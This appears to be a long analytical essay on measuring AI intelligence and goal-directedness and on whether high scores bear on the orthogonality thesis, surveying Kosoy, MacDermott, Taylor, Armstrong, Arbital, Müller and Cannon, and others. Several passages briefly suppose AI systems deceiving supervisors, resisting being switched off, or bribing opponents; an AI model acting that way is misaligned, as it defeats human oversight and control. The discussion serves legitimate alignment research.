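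Skalse and Abate prove more generally that a single Markov reward can replace an agent's several reward functions only if the overall goal is a weighted sum of them. Except in degenerate cases, it cannot express the goal of maximizing the worst of several results or the number of thresholds reached. A tester can still use those rules to compare agents, as in the earlier tables, but cannot give them to an agent as a single Markov reward.

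People may also have goals that do not rank every pair of outcomes. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) mention the view that happiness and justice have no common measure. Treating the two as equally good would not capture this view, because then the slightest improvement in one would settle the choice. Abel and colleagues recommend being open to other ways of describing goals.

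Finally, some goals are about what an agent could do. For example, "You should always be able to return to the start" does not require the agent ever to go back. In any one environment, a designer can list the states with no way back and penalise them, but Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward function expresses this goal in every environment. A tester who averages over many buildings would have to write a new reward function for each, but could use the same English sentence in all of them.

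The reward hypothesis therefore holds only for a precisely known class of goals, which excludes some ordinary ones. An average over reward functions omits the goals outside that class, no matter how many reward functions it includes.

### Is reward enough to produce intelligence?

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that we can understand intelligence and its associated abilities as serving to maximise reward. For example, an agent rewarded for finding food might have to learn to see, remember places and anticipate its rivals. In a review also called *Reward is Enough*, Wang sets out the stronger conclusion that powerful reinforcement learning agents could be a solution to artificial general intelligence.

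Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, replies that reward maximisation cannot explain many of the abilities the proposal lists, including language, perception and imitation. Another reply, *Scalar reward is not enough*, challenges the use of a single number as the reward. The results showing that some goals cannot be expressed as a reward do not refute the proposal, because an agent might acquire all these abilities while pursuing goals that can be.

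Even if reward were enough to produce intelligence, that would not justify measuring intelligence by reward. Exercise may be enough to make people strong, but we measure strength by what people can lift, however they became strong. Reward also produced the skills of Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent, but it stopped measuring those skills well once the coin moved.

### Paperclips and staples

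Jessica Taylor, a researcher in AI alignment, objects to the third claim. She argues that universal intelligence fixes the collection of observable reward as the goal for every agent, so it gives little credit to a system that is very effective at something else. In her view, this is the same kind of mistake as calling an enormously skilled paperclip-making machine stupid because it makes few staples, when its only goal is to make paperclips.

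Supplying goals at runtime solves part of this problem. The list can include both paperclips and staples, so the tester doesn't have to favour one over the other. A factory that makes whatever the tester orders will get a high average. But the agent must still adopt the goal it receives. Taylor's machine makes paperclips even when the order is for staples, so it succeeds at one goal and fails at the rest, like the fixed-goal agent. A machine that makes only staples scores equally badly, so the average no longer favours one machine over the other, but it penalises both.

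In principle, a tester could replace the part of a machine that holds its goal and then test the rest of the machine. This would work for a system built with a separate, replaceable goal. With other systems, the tester would first have to find out whether such a part exists, and changing the goal might also damage the system's skills.

Gamez, in *Measuring Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, also objects to measures based on goals and rewards. Two agents may work out the same plan for moving a heavy rock 50 metres, but only the stronger one can carry it out and get the reward. Goals can also be trivial. If a light switches on and off at random, an agent whose goals include every possible pattern will achieve one of them without doing anything.

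The rock example is also a problem for an average over supplied goals, unless the tester gives both agents the same body. The flickering light example is a problem for measures that count success at the agent's own goal, because almost any behaviour achieves something. An average over supplied goals avoids this problem because the tester chooses the goals.

### Kosoy's goal-directed intelligence

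The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy tries to define intelligence from behaviour alone. The tester looks for a goal that explains what the agent does, rather than supplying one.

Every policy is the best policy for some utility function and some *prior* (the agent's initial beliefs about its environment), so meeting this condition can't distinguish intelligent policies from others. The utility function can reward the agent for doing exactly what it does, or the prior can include a belief that any other action leads to disaster. Leike and Hutter used a prior of this kind to make AIXI follow an arbitrary policy.

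Kosoy therefore charges for complexity. Let $C$ be a cost that combines the length of a program with the computing time and memory it needs, both to prepare and to run. A policy $\pi$ has goal-directed intelligence of at least $g$ if there is a utility function $U$ and a prior $\zeta$ such that every policy $\pi'$ that does at least as well as $\pi$ satisfies

$$C(\pi') \ge C(U) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\zeta_0 \,\|\, \zeta) + g.$$

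The middle term measures how far the agent's prior departs from a general-purpose prior $\zeta_0$, which favours simple environments. An agent scores high if its goal and beliefs are simple but no simple policy can match its results. For example, if the goal has a complexity of 20 units, the prior departs from $\zeta_0$ by 10 and the simplest policy that does as well has a complexity of 100, then $g$ is 70 for that choice of goal and prior.

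In a discussion of the definition, a critic raised the contrived utility functions again. For any deterministic policy, one can write a utility function that gives reward only as long as the agent has done exactly what the policy prescribes. The description of this function is barely longer than that of the policy, so every such policy seems to pursue some goal efficiently. Kosoy replied that the definition already discards these functions. A utility function that contains the whole policy is about as long as the policy, and the policy is itself one of those that do at least as well by that function, so $g$ is close to zero. To score high, an agent needs a goal that is much simpler than its behaviour.

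A chess engine meets this condition. A short program can specify the goal of winning at chess, while playing as well as Stockfish takes either a long program or a lot of computation. The engine can therefore score high even though it has only one goal and would ignore any other. Taylor's paperclip machine could score high for the same reason.

In the four rooms, the fixed-goal agent's policy is to go to A. An agent's $g$ can never exceed the number of units needed to specify its policy. If the route takes 12 units to specify, the score is at most 12, minus the units needed to specify the goal and the prior. The random agent's policy also takes very few units to specify, and the told agent needs only four short routes and a way to read the instruction. All three scores are close to zero, so the measure gives almost no information about which agent is the best navigator.

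That is reasonable in such a small building. If the corridors were a vast maze that changed every night, an agent that always found A quickly would have to search well, and policies that use little compute might not match it. The agent could score high even though it only ever went to A.

The measure has an advantage over universal intelligence because changing the reference machine shifts $g$ by at most a constant, whereas some machines make AIXI repeat one action forever. That constant could still be larger than the differences between very simple policies, such as those in the four rooms. When two policies have the same goal and prior, a higher $g$ also implies better results, because some policy that matches the one with lower $g$ is too simple to match the other.

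Calculating $g$ is harder, because $g$ depends on all the policies that might do as well. Kosoy lists the amount of computation this requires as an open problem.

A high score also may not identify the agent's goal. Kosoy conjectured that sufficiently intelligent agents have well-defined goals. More precisely, if a policy scores high enough relative to each of two pairs of goal and prior, then acting optimally for one pair should be nearly optimal for the other. Kosoy later suspected that this formal statement is false, though another version might work. Without such a result, two quite different goals could explain the same intelligent behaviour equally well.

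Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, also dispenses with goals and rewards, but counts what a system can do. Its intelligence is

$$\frac{\log_2 N}{C},$$

where $N$ is the number of independent outputs it can produce in response to different inputs, and $C$ is now just the length of its full description in bits. The fixed-goal agent has one output whatever the instruction, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. If the told agent's description takes 100 bits, its four destinations give it a score of 0.02. This measure rewards flexibility, as the average score does, and gives the fixed-goal agent no credit for knowing its way to A.

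### Goals as predictions of behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we are justified in saying a system has a goal if doing so helps to predict its behaviour. The paper's measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, quantifies how much it helps. It compares two predictions of what the agent will do, whereas Everitt and colleagues' measure in the previous section compared an agent's results with its ability.

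In one example, a mouse is in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at the left or right end. An observer who knows nothing about the mouse's goal gives each direction a probability of one half. A second observer supposes that the mouse wants the cheese. Since the mouse may be clumsy, this observer can choose how competent to assume it is. For each level of success, the observer predicts the most random behaviour that achieves it, and so assumes nothing beyond the goal and that level of success.

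With $n$ options to choose from, the measure for a utility function $U$ is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\hat\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\log \hat\pi(d \mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\Big],$$

where $d$ is the decision, $s$ is what the agent sees, and $\hat\pi$ ranges over the predictions that the goal allows. The logarithms are natural. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction is also 80%. Its expected logarithm is

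$$0.8\log 0.8 + 0.2\log 0.2 \approx -0.50.$$

The uninformed prediction scores $\log 0.5 \approx -0.69$, so the mouse's goal-directedness is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese gets 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that moves at random gets 0.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is equally predictable from the same utility function. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could add a minus sign to the score in such cases. Multiplying the utilities by a constant does not change the score, and an agent has no goal-directedness towards something it cannot influence.

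If the tester doesn't know the goal, the measure uses the utility function from a stated class that best predicts the agent's behavior. If that class includes utility functions that depend directly on the agent's actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly the actions it takes. The measure avoids this by considering only utility functions of other variables, such as where the agent ends up. The paper also notes that, for an agent that takes instructions, these variables should include the instruction.

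The four-room example shows why. Suppose we treat the room where an agent ends up as the one it chose, and suppose the errors of the agent that is told its goal fall equally on the three wrong rooms.

| Agent | Utility may depend on the room | Utility may depend on the room and the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Told agent | 0 | 0.95 |
| Fixed-goal agent | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Random agent | 0 | 0 |

The told agent visits all four rooms equally often, so no preference among rooms predicts its behaviour. Its score rises to 0.95 when utility can depend on whether the room matches the instruction. The fixed-goal agent scores the maximum, $\log 4 \approx 1.39$, in both columns. This measure is the first here to separate the fixed-goal agent clearly from the random agent without being given a goal, and it also shows which room the fixed-goal agent is aiming for.

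The fixed-goal agent's behavior does not show that it is aiming for A. Each choice in this example leads to one room, so choosing a room is hardly different from choosing an action. An agent with a fixed habit of turning left would behave the same way if A were on the left. Starting the agent in different places would help to distinguish the two, because an agent aiming for A would change its route.

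The score is also a poor measure of skill. The mouse in the corridor reaches the maximum using only its sense of smell. A larger problem offers more decisions and allows a higher score, but the score still measures evidence that the agent is pursuing something. In a small grid world, MacDermott and colleagues widened the target region in steps, so that more policies would reach it, and measured the optimal agent for each region. The agent's goal-directedness towards reaching the region fell as the region widened, since reaching an easy target is weak evidence of aiming at it. When they allowed other utility functions, the score stayed high, because the agent headed for the nearest part of the region and a narrower goal predicted this well.

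The method requires running different policies in the environment, and the calculation may be impractical in large environments. It can also miss a goal entirely if the tester leaves out the variable the agent cares about.

### Achieving what is useful for almost any goal

Taylor's own proposal measures skill more directly. Taylor suggests that an agent is intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve *convergent instrumental goals*, which help with almost any final goal. For example, energy, materials and better technology would help an agent make either paperclips or staples. As with universal intelligence, a good strategy counts even if bad luck makes it fail in the actual world.

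Under this definition, the paperclip machine gets credit for its capability even if nobody knows that its goal is to make paperclips. The definition is also closer to what worries people about powerful machines. Taylor offers it as a rough definition and thinks it may have conceptual problems.

One problem with judging intelligence by the resources an agent acquires is that some goals make resources useless. An agent that wants to stop existing as soon as possible will not collect energy, however clever it is. An impatient agent will neglect long-term investments. Another problem is that many tasks leave no room for instrumental goals. A system that answers a single mathematical question has nothing to accumulate, and if it deliberately answers wrongly, it does not reveal its ability by acquiring resources either.

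The four rooms contain nothing that is useful for many purposes, so the proposal gives no result there. If the tester adds a master key and locks all the doors, the fixed-goal agent might fetch the key to enter A, which would show planning that also works for any other room. If A is left unlocked, the agent doesn't need the key, so its score falls even though its ability is the same. A fair test would have to put obstacles between the agent and its goal, which again requires some idea of what that goal is.

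### Measuring prediction instead of success

Gamez proposes measuring only how well a system predicts, not how well it succeeds. This is meant to separate its understanding of the environment from its goals and from its physical power to achieve them. A weak agent and a strong one would score the same if they predicted equally well what would happen to a rock.

Each prediction is a probability distribution over the system's own future internal states, such as the readings of its sensors. Gamez uses these instead of an outside description so that a dog is not marked down for failing to predict colours it cannot see. The distance between a predicted distribution $P$ and the actual one $Q$ is

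$$H(P,Q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{\sum_i \big(\sqrt{p_i} - \sqrt{q_i}\big)^2},$$

and the match is $1 - H$. If one of four readings is certain to follow, an agent that predicts it with certainty has a match of 1. An agent that gives each reading a probability of one quarter has a match of about 0.29. The measure adds up the matches over all the situations the agent can distinguish and gives more weight to predictions that are hard to compress, because simple environments are easy to predict. A further adjustment prevents an agent from doubling its score by mastering two environments that are almost the same.

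Gamez tested the measure on a simple agent in a maze. The program first tried every movement from every location to establish what the sensors would register. The agent then explored the maze, and the measure tracked its predictions as it learnt. This shows that one can calculate the score for a small system, but not that the score agrees with other evidence of intelligence.

This approach could reveal what the fixed-goal agent knows about places it never chooses to go. The tester could place the agent at various points in the building and record what it expects to see after each possible step. Accurate predictions about the corridors to B, C and D would show that it knows them. An agent that knows only the way to A would probably predict badly in those corridors. No other measure in this section could tell the two agents apart by their usual behaviour.

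However, the tester must be able to read the agent's predictions. A system that has learnt which way to turn may have no explicit expectations, and one that reports its expectations in words might misreport them. Gamez also acknowledges that someone has to decide which internal states count. A program could run thousands of counters, each increasing by one at every step, and predict them all perfectly. Gamez suggests weighting internal states by how closely they are connected to the environment.

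An agent can also predict well without being capable. It may know what lies behind every door and still be unable to plan a route. To test whether it can, the tester would have to ask for a plan, and the agent would again have to pursue a goal that someone else chose.

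## What a high average score shows about the orthogonality thesis

A system that scores well on many supplied goals can apply the same skills to any of them. This is at most indirect evidence for the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. The test varies the goals that a tester supplies, while the thesis is about the goals that a system pursues for their own sake. Inferring the thesis from a high score takes several steps, and some of them are weak.

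### The thesis and its narrower versions

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning, which is skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. An agent can have this skill even if its goals make no sense. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he doesn't care about pain on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on any other day. Parfit considers this irrational, but Bostrom takes no position because the man could still be excellent at getting what he wants.

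The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that strongly wants to become unintelligent may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is only about what is possible, and Bostrom notes that it does not imply that giving a superintelligent system a particular goal would be easy.

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong says the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. Armstrong defends a narrower thesis that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided the goal is not too complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. These conditions exclude a goal that takes the agent twenty years to look up each time, and a goal such as "I want to be much less efficient". For agents that people could build, Armstrong argues only that high intelligence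 puts very little constraint on final goals.

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference page edited by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form is that if making paperclips is a tractable goal, some possible agent makes paperclips for their own sake. The strong form adds that this agent need not be twisted, inefficient or defective, because wanting paperclips creates no difficulty beyond that of making them. Neither form covers goals that no agent could achieve, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

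Arbital's main argument supposes that aliens offer us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we make. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them, and we would still eat in the meantime. Finding the plan that yields the most paperclips is the same problem whether an agent is paid for them or wants them for their own sake, so an agent that wants them should be able to do at least as well.

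A test that supplies the goal at runtime resembles the aliens' offer. The tester asks for paperclips, and the system makes them for whatever reason it follows instructions.

### An argument from the average score

An argument from test results to the thesis needs four premises:

1. A system scores high on goals supplied from a wide set.
2. Fixing its goal input at one of these goals yields a system that scores high on that goal.
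3. The new system has that goal as a final goal.
4. The set stands for more or less any goal.

The conclusion is that high capability can go with more or less any final goal.

The argument includes the two middle premises because Bostrom pictures each agent as a point on a graph, with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other. If a system's only final goal is to follow instructions, testing it on a thousand goals gives a thousand scores but only one point on that graph. Holding the input fixed at each goal is supposed to turn this one system into a thousand, each with its own final goal.

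### What the average guarantees

A mean of 0.9 over ten equally weighted goals is compatible with perfect scores on nine of them and total failure on the tenth. More generally, if scores lie between 0 and 1 and the average is $S$, the share of the weight on goals where the system scores $t$ or less is at most

$$\frac{1-S}{1-t}.$$

With an average of 0.9, goals on which the system scores 0.5 or less can have at most 20% of the weight.

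A high average supports the claim that a system's level of skill can go with most of the tested goals, by weight. That may be enough for the thesis's "more or less any goal" if the failures have nothing in common. But if the system fails only at the one goal in ten that concerns other people's welfare, the results would fit the view that this level of skill goes only with certain kinds of goal. A tester would need the score for each goal to notice this.

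A failure also doesn't have to count against the thesis, because the goal may be impossible or the system may have refused to try.

### Fixing the goal

A goal-conditioned agent chooses its action from its history $h$ and the goal $g$. Fixing the input at a goal $g^*$ gives a new policy that depends only on the history:

$$\pi^*(a \mid h) = \pi(a \mid h, g^*).$$

The new agent acts exactly as the old one did when the tester supplied $g^*$, so it has the same expected success at that goal in the same environments. The second premise is therefore the safest of the four, as long as the old agent scored high on $g^*$ itself and not just on average.

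The environments may not stay the same, though. A test might last an hour, while a final goal may guide a system for years. A language model also reads more text as it works, and some of that text may contain other instructions, which can vary even if the opening instruction stays the same.

Suppose someone fixes the told agent's instruction at A in the four-room test. The agent still reaches A 90% of the time, but its average over all four goals falls from 0.9 to 0.25, the same as the fixed-goal agent's. Any agent that ignores the instruction and always ends up in one of the rooms gets this score, because its chances of ending in A, B, C and D add up to 1 and the average divides that sum by four.

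The agent hasn't lost any skill, so "high capability" in the conclusion cannot mean a high average score. It could mean success at the one remaining goal, but finding room A is a smaller achievement than finding any room on request. Or it could mean the ability to reach all four rooms, which the agent still has but no longer uses. The second meaning is closer to Bostrom's idea of intelligence, and the tester can restore the input to confirm that the agent still has this ability.

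### From an instruction to a final goal

The agent with the fixed input may not want to be in A. Its final goal may still be to go where the tester wants, and the fixed input may mislead it about where that is. Both explanations account for every trip to A. An agent that cared about the tester's wishes would try to go to C if it found out that someone had fixed its input and that the tester wanted it there, while an agent that wanted to be in A would not. The test scores don't show which kind of agent it is, so the third premise doesn't follow from them.

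One of Armstrong's replies is to count more as part of the agent. A person with a gun to their head will work hard at almost anything the gunman demands, and the gun does not change how intelligent they are. A designer could combine the threatened agent and the gunman in a single AI. The gunman part need not be clever, because it only has to measure progress towards the goal and punish the rest of the system when it makes too little. Armstrong also gives a gentler version, in which an employee works for a company's aims in return for money.

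Armstrong informally counts an outcome as an agent's goal if the agent brings it about from very different starting positions. By that standard, the combined system has the gunman's goal, even though the threatened part only wants to survive. The agent with the fixed input likewise has the goal of being in A.

However, a clever enough employee might deceive the company instead of doing the work. Armstrong considers a similar arrangement, in which a committee of human-level AIs supervises a superintelligent one, and accepts that this fails if the superintelligence can trick any such committee. The reply is therefore weakest at the highest levels of intelligence, which matter most to people who worry about the thesis. The reply also covers only goals that the supervising part can measure.

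Another of Armstrong's constructions avoids the problem with motives. It connects an ordinary human-level AI that has some final goal to an *oracle*, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world, including what would happen if someone took a certain action. The AI asks the oracle about each of its options and takes the one that best serves its goal, so the pair pursues that goal with superhuman foresight. The goal is final for the human-level AI, which makes the choices. A system that plans well for many supplied goals could serve as the oracle if it gave equally good advice whatever the goal.

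Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals* separately answers the claim that wanting something for its own sake makes an agent much better at getting it. It compares an agent that gathers resources to make paperclips with one that just wants to hoard resources. The paperclip maker needs matter, so it explores space, which requires building probes, which requires laying rails to move a cart of titanium. Each step has to fit the later ones. The hoarder faces the same kind of planning, and the final goal makes almost no difference to how either agent should lay the rails. Even if checking every step against a complicated goal took 5% more computation, a competent agent could do the extra computation.

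These replies make it plausible that an agent about as capable as the instructed one could have the goal as a final goal. That would be enough for the conclusion, even if fixing the input does not itself produce such an agent. But the test scores show only that the goal is tractable for a system with this level of skill. The strong form of the thesis is the step from that tractability to an equally capable agent that wants the goal for its own sake, and this step rests on Arbital's and Armstrong's arguments.

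In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Taylor questions that step. People who make paperclips for aliens do so because they believe the aliens will pay. As they learn more, they may change their minds about which aliens are honest or what the aliens would accept as a paperclip. The example therefore doesn't show a goal that stays fixed while intelligence grows.

Taylor also argues that beliefs and values are hard to separate. Suppose an agent always tries room A before room B. It may value A twice as much and think the two doors equally likely to be open, or it may value the rooms equally and think A's door twice as likely to be open. Its behaviour is the same either way. Taylor thinks greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values, but not so much that all agents end up with the same ones.

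This is a good objection to the idea of a final goal that no amount of learning can affect. It is weaker against a goal supplied in a test, because the scoring rule defines what counts as a paperclip, while a system with its own final goal has no such rule to consult when its understanding of the world changes.

### From the tested goals to nearly any goal

Most tested goals are useful, permitted and easy to check, as in the tests of language models, so a high average on them doesn't show how well a system would do on other kinds of goals.

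The goals missing from benchmarks include the ones people disagree about most. According to Arbital, the AI researcher Paul Christiano gives significant probability to the view that only some goals can remain stable in powerful systems, perhaps only goals defined by the system's own sense data, because training can supervise those adequately. In a comment on the page, Christiano says the thesis seems much more likely to fail for human values than for paperclips. A program or a judge can score benchmark goals, so they resemble the goals that even a sceptic like Christiano expects to remain stable. Adding many more programming tasks would therefore do little to settle the disagreement.

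Short tests can also make a goal look easier to combine with intelligence than it is. A tester might supply the goal "answer as badly as you can", and a capable model might do this perfectly for an hour. If the model instead had the final goal of becoming less intelligent, and worked at it for a year, it would lose the ability that made it good at the test. Armstrong's narrower thesis excludes such goals.

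Some goals affect how effective an agent is even when they aren't about intelligence, like those of the impatient agent described earlier. Taylor gives a stranger example, in which agents of the same design differ only in their goals. They all believe in Newton's physics and have preferences about how matter is arranged. A few want arrangements that are, unknown to them, working quantum computers, so pursuing their goals gives them computing power that the others never look for. Agents that like varied and interesting arrangements are also more likely to come across new physics than agents that want a uniform heap. Taylor concedes that the quantum computer case is odd because it depends on agents whose physics never improves. The result also depends partly on judging intelligence by the useful things an agent acquires, as Taylor proposes. An agent that wants a uniform heap may be very good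 at making one, even if it never discovers anything.

These examples do not refute the weak form of the thesis, which only requires that some suitable design exists for each goal. Arbital gives the example of AIXI*tl*, the computable variant of AIXI, which can pursue only goals defined by its sensory input, such as reward. It would be hard to adapt it to the goal of creating diamonds in the outside world. Another design might succeed where one system fails, so a single failure is poor evidence against the thesis. A success is better evidence for it, because one example is enough to show that something is possible.

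*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser could exist but argues that it would be unlikely to win a competition. As its understanding of physics improved, it would have to keep working out what "paperclip" means in the new terms, while rivals that valued intelligence itself would avoid this extra work. The essay doesn't estimate how much extra work this would be.

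A calculation by Christiano gives some idea of how much a small handicap would matter. Suppose two projects compete, and the productivity of each typically varies by a factor of two for unrelated reasons. A 5% handicap then lowers a project's chance of being more productive than its rival from 50% to about 48%. The effect would be larger with more competitors, or over a longer contest if the random differences averaged out. An ordinary benchmark can't measure this effect, because systems with different final goals don't compete for survival on it.

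### Intelligence that includes judging goals

Someone could accept the whole argument and still object that instrumental reasoning is only part of intelligence. Müller and Cannon (2021) raise this objection in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, where they respond to a standard argument that AI threatens human survival. That argument combines the orthogonality thesis with the claim that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Müller and Cannon think both claims are true, but in different senses of "intelligence". The claim about control concerns *general intelligence*, which is like human intelligence but greater. The orthogonality thesis holds for *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal. They cite Legg and Hutter's definition as an example of this second sense.

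People can reflect on their goals and change them. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps reconsidering what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They also mention an adult who lets a child win at chess because the point is for both of them to enjoy the game. The adult would score zero for that game on a test that supplied the goal of winning.

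They then imagine a superintelligent program that plays Go. People who worry about such a program suppose it could realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that can think so far outside the game would never conclude that some things are more important than winning at Go.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that an AI could consider changing its goal but would judge the change by the goal it already has. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to protect ecosystems instead would choose whichever goal leads to more paperclips, which is usually its present one.

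There are exceptions. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful AI threatens to destroy the maximiser and every paperclip it finds, but offers to maintain a mountain of $10^{17}$ paperclips if the maximiser adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems. The maximiser changes its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), by Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, argues that such changes would probably depend on an agent's intelligence and might give many different agents similar goals. That would link intelligence to final goals, though through dealings with other agents rather than moral insight.

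Häggström admits that the reply to Müller and Cannon is slightly circular, because it assumes that a stable final goal like making paperclips is possible. The reply would fail if objective moral truths existed, every sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and knowing them compelled an agent to act on them. Häggström is sceptical of this combination but does not rule it out. There may also be a middle case, in which intelligent agents settle on one of a limited number of goals.

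In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung argues that the thesis separates intelligence from motivation, not from moral understanding. A superintelligent system might write excellent papers on ethics and have no wish to act on them. It might also be able to reconsider its goals but have no motive to change them. Some philosophers hold that anyone who sincerely judges an action to be right must be motivated to do it. Dung replies that these philosophers would have to say the system was not making genuine moral judgements, which would not change how it behaves.

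According to Dung, a successful objection would have to show that an agent needs particular final goals to have or learn certain abilities. The philosopher Peter Railton comes close to this by suggesting that sensitivity to moral considerations may develop together with sensitivity to evidence, so that removing one would damage the other. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that a similar dependence exists in living things, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish.

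Dung thinks current AI gives some support to the opposite view, because researchers can train a system to do well on almost any reward function, provided that rewards are not too rare. But Dung leaves open whether an equally wide variety of reward functions could produce the ability to handle a wide range of real-world tasks. A high average on supplied goals doesn't settle this either, because the system acquired its abilities before the test. Its training may have needed particular rewards even if it can now follow almost any instruction.

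The usual reply to objections about the word "intelligence" is that danger depends on power. Arbital's example is an agent that can build Dyson spheres, huge structures that capture a star's energy. Defining intelligence to exclude this agent wouldn't stop it from using that energy to make paperclips. Bostrom similarly warns that a system may strongly influence the world without being fully rational. Müller and Cannon partly agree, since they expect that badly designed or badly used instrumental AI could do very significant damage.

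The reply is convincing about the meaning of the word "intelligence". But Müller and Cannon also doubt that an agent could become that powerful without coming to question its goals, and the reply doesn't settle that. We can't find out from a test with supplied goals, because it gives no credit for questioning a goal and lowers the score of a system that abandons one.

### Is orthogonality built into the measure?

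*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* points out that classical decision theory assumes from the start that an agent's knowledge and values are separate, by representing them with independent variables. For the same reason, *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* regards Legg and Hutter's definition as endorsing the orthogonality thesis. Its author, Michael Timothy Bennett, prefers to treat body, environment and goals as a single task, so that a system's purpose is what it does.

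The formula for the average score also treats the policy and the goal as separate inputs to $V(\pi, g, \mu)$. This only lets the tester measure how well each policy does on each goal. It does not make the orthogonality thesis true, because it could still turn out that no capable policy ever succeeds at making staples.

Defining intelligence as the average score would make the orthogonality thesis false, because only agents willing to pursue the supplied goals, for their own sake or as a means to something else, could get the highest scores. A fair statement of the thesis needs a measure that also credits an agent for skill at its own goals.

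Some machines are built with planning and goals separated. Armstrong describes an agent with one part that plans and a separate utility function that scores the outcomes. The orthogonality thesis is trivial for such an agent, because the designer can replace the function and leave the planner alone. Zero-shot agents that receive a task vector come fairly close to this design. When one of them does well with many vectors, it shows that its designers succeeded in making the skill reusable, but not that every route to high intelligence produces the same separation. Taylor, for example, doubts that human brains divide neatly into beliefs and values.

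Defenders could also make the thesis true by definition if they excluded every goal that turned out to be incompatible with intelligence, because "any goal" would then mean only "any goal that an intelligent agent can have". One commenter on the Arbital page notes that defenders already exclude circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

Arbital's version of the orthogonality thesis makes an exception for intractable goals, but the exception covers only the difficulty of finding actions that achieve the goal. If an agent had special trouble continuing to want paperclips, or designing a successor that wanted them, that trouble would count against the thesis.

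### Scores that would count against the strong form

A low score on a supplied goal is not enough to refute the strong form, because the goal may be hard for any system. The strong form is a claim about two ways of pursuing the same goal, so testing it requires two scores for each goal, one from a system that pursues it on instruction and one from a system with the same resources that has it as a final goal. If the strong form is true, the second score should be about as high as the first for tractable goals that don't refer to the agent's intelligence.

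The following invented results would be bad news for the strong form.

| Goal | Capability of the systems | Score on instruction | Score as a final goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoard metal | Moderate | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Hoard metal | High | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Make paperclips | Moderate | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Make paperclips | High | 0.90 | 0.45 |

Systems whose final goal is making paperclips score only slightly below the instructed systems at the moderate level, but half as much at the high level. Systems whose final goal is hoarding metal show no such gap. The instructed systems do equally well at both goals, so the difficulty of making paperclips doesn't explain the difference. If researchers found this pattern across many designs and training methods, it would suggest that high ability is much more compatible with some final goals than with others. The weak form of the thesis might still hold, because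 some other possible design could do better.

How large a gap would count against the thesis depends partly on how the thesis is defined. In the comments on Arbital's page, Yudkowsky suggests that it holds if a paperclip maximiser can be about 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with equivalent resources. Christiano had assumed a stricter standard, under which efficiency must approach 100% as systems become more sophisticated. A gap that stayed at 5% would meet only Yudkowsky's standard. In the table, the paperclip makers are exactly 95% as successful at the moderate level, so only the fall to 50% would count as a failure under both standards.

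The test should also run long enough for the systems to revise themselves or build successors. Two systems might do equally well at first, but one might later gradually stop making paperclips. If this happened repeatedly with some final goals and not with others, it would be the kind of special difficulty that, according to Arbital, would contradict the thesis.

To fill in the last column, researchers would need to know each system's final goal, and they have no reliable way to find it out. A low score there might only mean that training failed to produce a system that wanted paperclips. Armstrong notes that such failures alone don't suggest that intelligent systems share the same goals, because accidents in training could just as easily produce a wider range of goals. If the failed paperclip makers wanted many different things, poor training would be the likelier explanation. If nearly all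 of them hoarded metal, whatever goal their designers had intended, that would be much stronger evidence against the strong form.

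## Whether values and capability vary together in trained models

The orthogonality thesis is about which systems could exist, but someone deciding whether to trust the next model wants to know whether more capable models tend to have better values, worse ones or neither. Researchers who compared dozens of models report correlations ranging from strongly positive to strongly negative, and much of that spread comes from how they test for values.

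### Possible and uncorrelated

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any goal. Some of those combinations could still be rare, so the thesis allows a system's intelligence to be evidence about its goals. The name can suggest otherwise because statisticians sometimes use "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated".

Suppose developers have built 100 systems:

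| | Benign goals | Other goals |
|---|---|---|
| High capability | 45 | 5 |
| Low capability | 20 | 30 |

All four combinations of capability and goals exist in this collection. But 90% of the highly capable systems have benign goals, compared with 40% of the others, and the correlation between capability and benign goals is about 0.52. It is therefore reasonable to expect a highly capable system from this collection to have benign goals.

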